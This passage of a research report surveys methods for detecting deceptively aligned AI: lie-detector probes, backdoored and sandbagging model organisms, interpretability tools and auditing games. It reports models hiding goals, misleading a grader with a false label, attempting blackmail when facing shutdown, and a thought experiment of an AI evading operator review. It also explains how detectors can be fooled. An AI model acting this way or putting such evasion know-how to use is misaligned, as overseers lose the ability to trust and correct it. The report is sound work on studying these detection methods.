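| A deceptively aligned model writes correct code in a test | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A deceptively aligned model denies its aims in a test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A perfect lie detector would miss a deceptively aligned model while it was writing correct code. Detecting evaluation awareness would also flag an aligned model with the same awareness. Even finding an unintended aim wouldn't show that a model is deceptively aligned, because it could be pursuing that aim openly.

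Developers can get around part of this problem by asking the model whether it has aims it hasn't disclosed. A deceptively aligned model then has to confess, evade the question or lie, and a lie detector might catch the lie. Smith and colleagues suggest this as one use for such a detector. The method works only if the model represents the aim as its own when it answers, and if the detector tracks what the model believes rather than something that merely correlates with it.

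### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, described why a model's beliefs may be hard to read and named the problem "eliciting latent knowledge". The main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show, and predicting well requires tracking what happens in the vault. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the image would look normal, but the AI's internals might still represent the theft. Researchers want to train a "reporter" that reads those internals and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

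They have to train the reporter on cases that people can label. For any case x, let k(x) be the answer that follows from what the AI knows, and b(x) the answer that a person watching the camera would believe. Suppose people label 10,000 cases correctly. Then k(x) = b(x) on all 10,000, so a reporter that computes k and a reporter that computes b both get a perfect score. Their answers differ only when the camera misleads people, as in the theft, and nobody can supply the right label for those cases. Training might even favor b, because if the AI represents the vault in terms very different from ours, translating its knowledge could be harder than predicting what a person would say.

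Lie detectors face the same problem. A probe trained on contextual falsehoods could learn to detect either that the model believes a statement is false or that a reader of the transcript would call it false, and the labels fit both. Introspective falsehoods can distinguish the two, because two models can give the same denial when only one of them is lying.

### Why confirmed examples are hard to obtain

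Researchers also need examples of strategic deception to test a detector on, and Smith and colleagues found that apparent examples often have another explanation. In one scenario from MASK, a public set of prompts that pressure models to lie, the model plays a secret service agent. The president asks whether some documents are still secure after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was yes, but the reply read like a scene in a novel, beginning "I snap to attention". When the researchers asked Gemini who would be likely to write such prompts, its answer was often an AI safety researcher. A novelist who writes a liar's dialogue isn't trying to fool the reader, so a good detector of deceptive intent might give this reply a low score.

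In another test, the user asked a question about viruses and said that a correct answer would help build a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong answer and then wrote that it had done so to disrupt the plan. It probably wasn't trying to trick the user, since it disclosed this. The prompt had told it to reply with a single letter, so the wrong answer may have been a way to obey without helping.

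Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. By contrast, Gemini almost always dropped the fictional roles in MASK when they told it to stop role-playing. They conclude that the prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its answer was false but not a lie.

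Misleading behavior that emerges from training can be just as ambiguous. One model was trained to summarize loan applications on data that favored some nationalities, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality. It learned to describe applicants from the disfavored countries more critically, and the monitor did not catch this bias. The model might have planned this, or it might have acquired a reflex to write harsher summaries for some applicants.

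Researchers can settle some of these cases by reading the model's written reasoning, since a model that writes "I will mislead the user" leaves little doubt. But if they rely only on written reasoning for their labels, they will label any deception the model doesn't write down as honest. They then can't tell whether a probe detects deception or only the model writing about it. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple cases might also work on strategic deception, but researchers would still need confirmed examples of strategic deception to test this.

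### Deception without a deceptive thought

Better labels wouldn't help if the AI's thinking contained no thoughts about deception to label. A 2023 thought experiment describes an AI that designs experiments for a biology lab. Its developers have trained it so thoroughly against deception that any thought about misleading its operators shuts down. The lab responds slowly to long lists of instructions because the operators are reviewing them. The AI notices the delay but can't think about the reason, so it treats the delay as an ordinary obstacle.

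The AI's attempts to analyze the delay keep stalling, so it tries a method that has worked on other problems. It converts the situation into an abstract graph and searches for the best path, as a route planner does with a map. The best path is to send about a dozen small requests first and then the long list on a particular weekday. The AI has found a way around its operators' review without thinking about avoiding it.

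Each step would be useful and harmless in other work, and developers couldn't train the AI to stop looking at problems in new ways without making it much less capable. The deception benefits the AI because of how the lab works, and a capable system can discover this in many ways. If the developers asked this AI whether it had tried to avoid review, it might honestly say no.

The story is deliberately fanciful, and its AI isn't deceptively aligned in this report's sense, because it has no plan to behave well until it is safe to stop. Still, the story challenges FAR.AI's hypothesis that a deceptive model needs a strong representation of the truth it is hiding. The hypothesis is plausible for a model that has to keep its lies consistent over many conversations, but less plausible for one whose plan came out of an abstract search.

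### What the sleeper-agent probes may have detected

The most encouraging early evidence came from Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). It tested the models mentioned earlier that have a backdoor, meaning they misbehave only when a certain trigger appears in the input. The researchers built a probe from a question, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, by using the difference between the activations for the answers "yes" and "no" as a direction. Inputs that would make the model misbehave almost always scored higher along this direction than other inputs, even though the researchers hadn't used any examples of the misbehavior to find it.

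The backdoor training may have created this signal. It trains a network to behave very differently when the trigger is present, which favors a strong internal signal for the trigger. Suppose the activations on an ordinary input are h₀, and the trigger adds a fixed list of numbers u. A probe with direction w gives ordinary inputs a score of w·h₀ and triggered inputs a score of w·h₀ + w·u. If w·h₀ always lies between −1 and 1, and w·u is 5, every ordinary input scores at most 1 and every triggered input scores at least 4, so the probe separates them perfectly even if w has nothing to do with deception.

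However, the direction derived from the "yes" and "no" answers gave the triggered inputs high scores, whereas a meaningless direction would have been just as likely to give them low ones. This is some evidence that the models connected the trigger with danger.

Shortcuts can badly inflate a detector's results. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested sandbagging detectors that used embeddings (lists of numbers that summarize a text). The detectors had 89 percent recall when the test mixed texts from different models, but only 2 percent when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model. They had learned to recognize which model wrote the text. Anthropic's probes used activations from inside a single model, so they couldn't have relied on model identity, but they could have relied on a similar shortcut by detecting the switch that the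 backdoor training had installed.

Nobody would deliberately install such a switch in an ordinary model. A deceptively aligned model would still need a mechanism that determines when it stops behaving well, and that might produce a comparable signal. But the signal might appear only when the model has an opportunity to misbehave, as in the network that sabotages code when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048.

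### One direction or several

Results from Natarajan and colleagues suggest that different kinds of deception don't all use the same direction, so developers may not be able to find one with easy examples and then use it to look for deceptive alignment. Their generic probe had an AUROC of 0.984 on one set of straightforward lies that a model told on instruction, but only 0.518 on sandbagging. A probe built from instructions about concealment scored 0.657 on sandbagging. On lies told under pressure, the generic probe did worse than guessing, while a probe built for that kind of lie scored 0.697. *Caught in the Act* (2025), by Boxo and colleagues, also reports that models can represent deception along many directions at once.

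This has at least two possible explanations. Concealing a skill and inventing a fact may involve different computations, in which case deceptive alignment might have a direction that no existing dataset would reveal. Or a network may store the same information in several places, in which case developers need to find only one usable copy.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found some evidence that different falsehoods have a lot in common. They kept the number of training transcripts fixed and varied how many of their 28 sources the transcripts came from. With 39,000 transcripts, using 14 sources instead of all 28 changed the AUROC for detecting secret side tasks by at most 0.005. But 14 sources may already have been varied enough, and all of them contain false statements, so the experiment can't show whether a model that says nothing false has a recognizable signal.

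### Models that deny a hidden goal

Cooney and colleagues tried to create lies that would be impossible to recognize without knowing the model. They first examined seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most believed what they were supposed to be hiding. One earlier organism was trained to assume the user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. In new situations, it still assumed the user was a man 23 percent of the time.

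For their own organisms, they wrote instructions describing a secret and collected a model's responses while it followed them. They then removed the instructions and trained the model on lightly edited versions of those responses. To check whether the secret had become more than a stock answer, they gave the models tasks where it mattered indirectly, such as translating a sentence about visiting a bakery into French, where the verb and adjective endings depend on the speaker's gender. The organisms based on Qwen 3.6 27B used the intended gender in 78 percent of such tasks. Organisms trained to fail math questions in English reasoned about doing so on 94 percent of new math questions.

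The "did you lie?" probe described earlier held up best on these models, but its median AUROC fell from 0.87 for lies told on instruction to 0.75, and its balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A classifier based on the probabilities of answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions fell from an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.62. A language model that read the chain of thought had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because every lie in the test was visible there.

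Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The "weak hope" is that a detector provides useful evidence alongside other methods. The "strong hope" is that it supports claims such as a 95 percent probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope well out of reach for current methods.

Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the probes in these results as ineffective, which is a stronger claim than an AUROC of 0.75 supports. They tested their own probes, trained on the FIBS dataset, on seven of the same kinds of organism and an eighth of their own. They asked each model whether it had a particular goal. The denial was a lie when they asked about the model's own hidden goal and honest when they asked about another organism's. They then deleted the written reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?",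 and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

The probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hid an assumption about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the math sandbagger. Since Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the probes mainly on contextual falsehoods, a probe that had learned only to detect contradictions in the transcript should have done poorly. The high scores are therefore good evidence that the probes also used something about what the model believed.

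Recall was less impressive, with the probes catching a median of 40 percent of the lies when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 percent of honest denials. Suppose a developer takes these rates as typical and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden goal. One denial that raises no alarm would lower that estimate only to about 6.4 percent. Asking more questions would help if the errors were independent, but the probe caught only 5 percent of the sandbagger's lies, so it would probably keep missing that model's lies.

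The two studies used different probes, training data and questions, so it's hard to say what caused the improvement. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probe with the "did you lie?" probe on lies and honest answers to control questions. Their probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, and the older one had 0.75. But on the math sandbagger the older probe did slightly better, at about 0.74 against 0.70. A simple linear probe trained on FIBS had a median between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on which of four deeper layers it read, so a better choice of probe might account for much of the gap.

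### What the model's own answer reveals

A much simpler method did about as well as the probes. After asking "Did you respond truthfully?", Hollinsworth and colleagues calculated the model's own "self-report" score:

log p(No) − log p(Yes)

Here p(Yes) and p(No) are the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. If it assigns 99 percent to "Yes" and 1 percent to "No" after an honest denial, the score is about −4.6, using natural logarithms. If it assigns 90 and 10 percent after a lie, the score is about −2.2. The model would usually claim to be truthful both times, but the higher score still identifies the lie.

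This method had a median AUROC of 0.913 on the eight organisms, compared with 0.908 for the probe, and its median recall was 39 percent. It needs only the model's output probabilities, so it counts as behavioral evidence. Examining the activations therefore added little on average for these models.

The probes had a clearer advantage on politically sensitive questions, where models developed in China sometimes make false statements. The probes scored at least 0.98 on every Qwen model tested except the smallest, while self-report scored between 0.70 and 0.96 across all the Qwen models. However, a language model labeled the answers, and the test left out the 81 to 92 percent that the labeling model didn't rate as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful. The labels are also more direct evidence that an answer was false than that the tested model knew it was false.

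A deceptively aligned model might learn to answer "Yes" with near certainty, which would defeat self-report. That is a reason to keep working on probes, but the model organisms don't show that a probe would still work on such a model.

### A goal that appears only for some users

Hollinsworth and colleagues made their own model organism, which promotes Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out computer chips. The last line of the model's instructions says whether the user is an enterprise customer or has a free account. With enterprise customers, it recommended Bird Labs in answer to 158 of 159 questions about chips, and denied having a hidden goal whenever anyone asked. With free users, it never recommended Bird Labs but gave the same kind of denial.

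The probe separated the enterprise denials from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 94 percent of them at a 2 percent false-positive rate. For free users, the AUROC was 0.745 and the probe flagged only 2 percent of the denials, even though the weights were identical. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free account activates a different persona, a character with its own behavior and beliefs, and that this persona may in some sense believe that it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe was right not to flag its denials.

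The free version's denials concerned the same goal as the enterprise version's, and they scored somewhat higher than denials of other goals. So a small part of the enterprise signal may come from the topic, or from traces of the goal that remain when it isn't active. But neither explains why the probe caught 94 percent of the enterprise denials.

Being right about the persona may not be enough for developers. If they tested this model only with free accounts, they would conclude that it had no hidden goal and release a model that misled its enterprise customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that limited understanding of personas is currently the bottleneck for using probes to audit models before release.

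This example is closer to a backdoor than to deceptive alignment. The model behaves well with free users because it has no goal to hide in that setting, whereas a deceptively aligned model behaves well because of its goal. That goal must therefore influence its behavior during testing, at least if the model decides each time whether to cooperate. If it has settled into a habit of cooperating until something unusual happens, its activations during a test might look much like those of the persona that free users see.

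### The math sandbagger

The math sandbagger fails questions in English that it answers correctly in Spanish. Hollinsworth and colleagues noticed that in its reasoning it tended to write "I am trained to" underperform, whereas other model organisms wrote that they knew or did something. They speculate that this wording may have confused the probe, or that the model didn't really believe it had a hidden goal when it answered.

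The researchers also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations without seeing the text. The oracle also did worse on the sandbagger than on any other model organism, with an AUROC of 0.80, and it caught 6 percent of the sandbagger's lies at a 2 percent false-positive rate. The researchers then had the sandbagger answer a math question before they asked about its goal. With the sandbagger's wrong answer in the previous turn, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

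They take this as evidence that the probe works and that the model hadn't fully believed it had the goal until it saw an example. But the score could have risen even if the model's belief about itself hadn't changed, because the wrong answer also added evidence to the transcript that the model was underperforming. When a model fails an easy problem and then denies underperforming, its denial is closer to a contextual falsehood, the kind the probe was trained to detect.

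The sandbagger's reasoning also makes their explanation harder to accept. The researchers kept only lies where the chain of thought stated the hidden goal, so the model had written about underperforming just before denying it. They deleted that reasoning in the main test, and the model might not have recalled the goal without it. But they left the reasoning in for the comparison with the "did you lie?" probe, and the AUROC was only 0.70.

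If a low score can show that the model lacks a belief, a probe can never fail this kind of test. Researchers would need to establish the belief independently of the probe, and for the sandbagger the two best sources, its training and its written reasoning, both suggest that it knew. An auditor could also try to improve detection by bringing out the hidden behavior first, but would have to guess what that behavior was before doing so.

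## Reading goals and plans from a network's internals

If developers could read a model's aims, they wouldn't have to ask about them and hope to recognize a lie. But aims are harder to read than lies. A lie occurs in a particular statement, so researchers know which activations to examine and can compare them with those for an honest statement. An aim may affect only some of what a model does and otherwise exist only in the weights. For example, a single weight could be what would make a network sabotage code if its input contained the factors of RSA-2048.

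An aim may also have no single representation. Suppose a shopping assistant praises expensive products and rarely mentions free alternatives. It acts as if it wants to increase sales, but it might have learned two separate habits that don't involve the idea of sales. Researchers could fully understand both habits and never find a goal. To tell the difference, they could test the assistant in a situation where praise would put the customer off. A model that wanted sales would stop praising the product, while one with only the habits would probably continue.

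"Reading a goal" can also mean finding a plan, a search or an objective. In a navigation program, the plan is the chosen route, the search is the comparison of possible routes, and the objective is the measure used to compare them, such as travel time, which stays the same from one trip to the next. Someone who found the chosen route in the program's memory would know where the car was going to turn, but not necessarily whether the program was minimizing travel time or distance. Developers mainly need to know the objective to recognize deceptive alignment, but most of the good evidence is about plans.

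### A rhyme chosen in advance

A language model writes one token at a time, but it can select a later word before reaching it. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 3.5 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that the model already represented "rabbit" as a candidate at the end of the first line, before writing the second.

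Researchers often look for such representations among the features of a sparse autoencoder. An attribution graph also estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used an attribution graph to study a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The graph showed that the model had worked out an answer ending in 91 before it used the tool, and that it relied more on this answer than on the tool's result. Both methods still require someone to work out what each feature represents.

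### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders to produce descriptions that people can simply read. They start with three copies of a language model. The first is the model they want to study, which they leave unchanged. The second, the verbalizer, receives the activations of one layer at one token, written h, and produces a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The third, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to work out what h was. Training minimizes

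E‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here AR(z) is the reconstructor's output, ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers, and E means the average over many activations and descriptions. For example, if h is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstructor produces (0.5, 0.7), the error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The reconstructor learns by supervised training, with the original activations as targets. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. The researchers don't need to know what the activations mean, so they can train on any text.

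This formula doesn't require the description to make sense to a person. The verbalizer and the reconstructor could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on readable summaries by another Claude model, and later penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far. They tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. None of these changes made the reconstructions much worse, so the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

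They measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the error divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. A reconstructor that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 when finished.

The descriptions for the carrot couplet suggested that Opus 4.6, like Haiku 3.5, had planned to end with "rabbit". To test this, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in a description. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activations at the end of the first line. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house".

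The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers also tried replacing the activations entirely with the reconstruction from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6 but consistently worked on Haiku 3.5 when they used the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. So they may have been changing the wrong layer of Opus 4.6.

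Adding something related to "mouse" might also make the word more likely without changing any plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and altered the activations to match, it gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention any particular number, so the descriptions had probably captured something the model used to decide. But the model's choice depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment couldn't be repeated through Anthropic's public interface.

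### Descriptions that are wrong in detail

The descriptions often contain false statements. One description of the carrot couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the couplet. A description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore recommends reading the descriptions for themes and confirming them by other methods.

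One such theme helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which suggested that the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. This strongly supports the descriptions, because anyone could check the data.

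Researchers can check the verbalizer's statements about a text against the text, but they have no such record of what a model was thinking. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it might infer something that the activations suggest but don't contain. If it reported that a model wanted to escape, researchers would have to find out whether this was a fact about the model or a plausible guess about a story the model was reading.

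An activation oracle, the type of tool that did poorly on the math sandbagger, answers specific questions instead of writing a general description. Karvonen and colleagues coined the name in 2025. Researchers train an oracle on activations from conversations where they already know the answer, for example because an earlier instruction told the model what to talk about. An oracle can cover something a general description would omit, but the question may also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question could change the scores by 10 percent in either direction. Asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

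As with lie detectors, developers have no confirmed examples of what they most want oracles to find. An oracle trained to report a conversation's topic would have to generalize far beyond its training to report a model's goals.

### Words that a model is ready to use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) uses a Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change in a layer's activations would change the network's final activations, both at the same token and at later ones. Averaging this effect over 1,000 texts gives one table of multipliers for each layer. Multiplying a layer's activations by its table estimates their contribution to the final layer, and the model's usual last step converts that estimate into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activations tend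 to make the model say, now or later. Because of the averaging, a word can score highly even if the model never says it in that conversation.

The researchers also used the lens on another couplet, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed a line about a soldier marching into the night with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When they swapped the directions for "fight" and "light" in the activations, the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". This is better evidence of planning than the change from rabbit to mouse, because the new rhyme also changed the word before it. "Morning" fits naturally with "light", so the model seems to have chosen it to suit an ending it hadn't yet written.

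These plans cover only a few words, and choosing a rhyme doesn't require an aim that lasts beyond the poem. A plan to behave well until deployment would have to influence a model across many separate conversations.

### Search in a box-pushing game

To study search, researchers have mostly used much smaller networks. In Sokoban, a grid-based puzzle game, an agent has to push boxes onto targets. It can't pull them, so one bad push can make a puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, without a separate program for simulating moves. They counted its behavior as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and used them to choose its moves.

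For every square, the researchers trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both probes could also predict "never". Each used only 32 activations, all belonging to that square. To test whether a probe could predict the moves from the board alone, the researchers trained others directly on the board, and these did far worse.

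When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some puzzles the network began with a short route that was blocked and replaced it with a longer one, which suggests that it was evaluating its plans. Its plans also became more accurate when the researchers made it wait five moves before acting.

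To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers built puzzles with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent then walked the long way in 90 to 99 percent of trials, compared with 28 to 34 percent when they added random directions. Attempts to change a box's route succeeded less often, in 56 to 81 percent of trials, compared with 4 to 32 percent with random directions.

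In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how a network of the same type performs this search. They found the plan directly in sets of activations they call path channels, so they didn't need probes. Each channel has one number for every square and stands for one or more directions. A high number in a "down" channel means a box on that square will move down.

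The network's weights extend each path from square to square. When a path reaches a wall, the weights produce negative numbers that travel back along it and erase its last few steps, so another path can replace it. If a box has two possible routes, the stronger one suppresses the other. The researchers tested this account by deleting the information that channels carried over from the previous step. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 percent, while doing it to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 percent.

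This is unusually detailed evidence of search inside a network, but the researchers had several advantages. They knew what task the network was performing, its activations had the same layout as the board, and they could guess in advance that it would represent the movement of boxes. Someone looking for search in a large language model might not know which outcomes the model was comparing. Taufeeque and colleagues say it is unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

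### How much of an objective researchers have found

The same Sokoban network shows that an objective can be missing from where a researcher would expect it. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points for every move, so shorter solutions scored better. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network usually favors the shorter route, but its path channels don't give each route a value that falls with its length. The network extends its paths only a few squares at a time, so the shorter route usually connects a box to a target first and then suppresses the longer one. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

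The network thus prefers short routes because of how its weights build paths, and no activation in the path channels represents "shorter is better". Taufeeque and colleagues present this preference as a harmless example of a learned objective that differs from the training reward. They found the mismatch by studying the weights, which they could do because the network was small.

In language models, the clearest signs of an objective come from model organisms. One is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic's researchers trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, it adds chocolate to recipes because it has learned that reward models score this highly, and it conceals its reasons. Gurnee and colleagues applied their lens to such an organism just before it answered ordinary questions. "Reward" and "bias" appeared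 among the top 25 words even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a version without the hidden objective.

If this result held for other models, researchers could find a model's aim even in conversations unrelated to it. But the organism had been trained on many documents about the biases of reward models, and the words may show only that it associates this subject with itself. They don't show whether it aims to satisfy reward models or only has information about their flaws.

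A second organism raises the same question. Its developers first trained it on documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then on tasks where it learned to cheat. When asked for a program to check credit card numbers, it had no reason to cheat, but the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes this as a malicious goal that was evident even when the model wasn't acting on it. However, the words already appeared after the training on documents, before the model was rewarded for cheating. They became more frequent after it learned to cheat, so they probably reflect a mixture of knowledge about cheating and a disposition to cheat. On requests that didn't involve programming, the lens showed nothing unusual.

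The results also depend on which layer researchers read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained natural language autoencoders on a model organism that exploits reward models. At a layer just before the middle of the network, the descriptions mentioned reward models and sometimes named the invented study from which the organism had learned about them. At a layer two-thirds of the way through, they often mentioned particular habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. An investigator who read only the later layer might conclude that the model had odd habits but no objective. Even with the earlier layer, automated investigators found the objective in only a minority of attempts.

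In frontier models, the most advanced in general use, researchers have mostly found short-lived intentions. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a programming shortcut called a macro after being told not to, then wrote "No_macro_used=True" in its code. The descriptions suggested that it intended the label to mislead the grader. In a staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails about an executive's affair and plan to shut the model down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", then "threat" and "survival".

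The word "survival" might appear in the readings whether or not the model has a goal of surviving, because understanding the email could be enough to produce it. The same readings included "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words like these, Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials, compared with none before. This result shows a harmful tendency under one condition, but not whether a single objective produced it or whether that objective would persist in other situations.

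### Aims that a model can't put into words

The verbalizer and the Jacobian lens both depend on what a model can express in language. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the part of the activations that their lens can read. It holds at most a few dozen concepts and accounts for no more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations. When they removed its contents, the model lost almost all of its ability to do multi-step reasoning, but it still wrote fluently and could find facts in a passage about as well as before.

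In one experiment, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, because it was using its knowledge of the language in a form that the replacement hadn't changed.

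Sometimes the lens doesn't show the relevant information. When the model continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and the model gave the correct count. So a model can use information without representing it in words until a question requires that.

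An aim might work in the same way. The lens might detect a model inventing excuses, because that probably takes the kind of reasoning that depends on the J-space, but miss a model that cooperates out of habit. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently practiced misaligned behavior might bypass the J-space. Their lens also mainly detects concepts that fit into a single token, and no single token expresses a plan like "behave well until nobody can retrain me".

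Natural language autoencoders cover more of the activations, but a description that explains 70 percent of the variance could still miss an aim, because a small component can strongly affect what a model does. In experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, the J-space contained only 6 to 7 percent of the variance in a typical concept's representation. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, while swapping all the rest did so in only 5 percent.

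The verbalizer also begins as a copy of the model under study, so it may be unable to describe what that model can't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, which may be unable to say what triggers the backdoor even though other methods can detect the trigger in its activations. A linear probe doesn't need the model to be able to describe an aim, but it does need labeled examples of that aim.

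## Whether audits find hidden objectives

Developers can combine several detection methods in an alignment audit, where investigators look for hidden objectives and other unwanted dispositions. They use whatever they have access to, which can include conversations with the model, its training data and its activations. Researchers test how well audits work by playing auditing games, in which one team gives a model a flaw and other people try to discover it without knowing what it is.

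### The 2025 auditing game

Marks and colleagues (2025) proposed these games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their target was the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that adds chocolate to recipes because it believes reward models score this highly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how it acquired that objective. It first trained on text that included documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, like the one for chocolate, but others could hurt people, such as a preference for answers that don't recommend seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

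Auditors had to find the single objective behind dozens of a model's odd behaviors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found it. But interpretability was not solely responsible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier successes at this task "crucially relied on training data access". Anthropic explains that interpretability tools had worked by helping auditors trace the model's odd behavior back to the data that caused it. Real developers also have their training data, but it may not contain a document that describes the objective.

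### Automated auditors

People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors for good statistics. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken and colleagues (2025) therefore built AI agents to play the games. Their investigator agent could talk to the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It won the 2025 game 13 percent of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent.

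If each attempt wins 13 percent of the time, four independent attempts would include at least one win 43 percent of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), so the extra copies seem to have helped less than one might hope. The copies may have made the same early guesses, or the step that combined their results may have failed to pick out the right answer. Bricken and colleagues also developed the agent on this game, so it might do worse on a new one.

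Another of their agents held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviors. A commenter noticed that the agents had missed two of the more worrying ones, which were doing research badly on purpose and writing programs to pass only the known tests. These behaviors appear only in particular tasks and can look like incompetence, which might make them harder to find through conversation.

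### Winning without the training data

The investigator agent could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target's own data, but it failed with one trained on text that lacked the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that the first autoencoder was little more than a complicated way to search the data for incriminating passages.

Anthropic repeated the game with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions, and trained them only on generic text. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no knowledge of the 2025 game. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor won 12 to 15 percent of the time with the autoencoders and less than 3 percent without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the audited model to put chocolate in a recipe, read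 the descriptions for each part of the answer, and found one that described the habit as a known bias of reward models.

This is the best evidence so far that reading activations can lead an auditor to an objective. But the component that writes the descriptions began as a copy of the target, so it had already learned the content of the invented documents. Its mentions of reward models may have come partly from that training rather than from the activations it was describing. An auditor would still discover that the target had learned about these biases, and could then test whether it acted on them.

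The descriptions also helped auditors more with explaining the odd habits than with finding them. Auditors that had the descriptions didn't discover significantly more habits. When an auditor could search the data from the first stage of training, the descriptions added nothing, because it often searched for a term like "reward model" and found the invented paper almost immediately. Auditors with all the training data did worse than auditors with only the first stage. They expected misalignment to come from later training and mostly searched there.

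### Which tools help on other models

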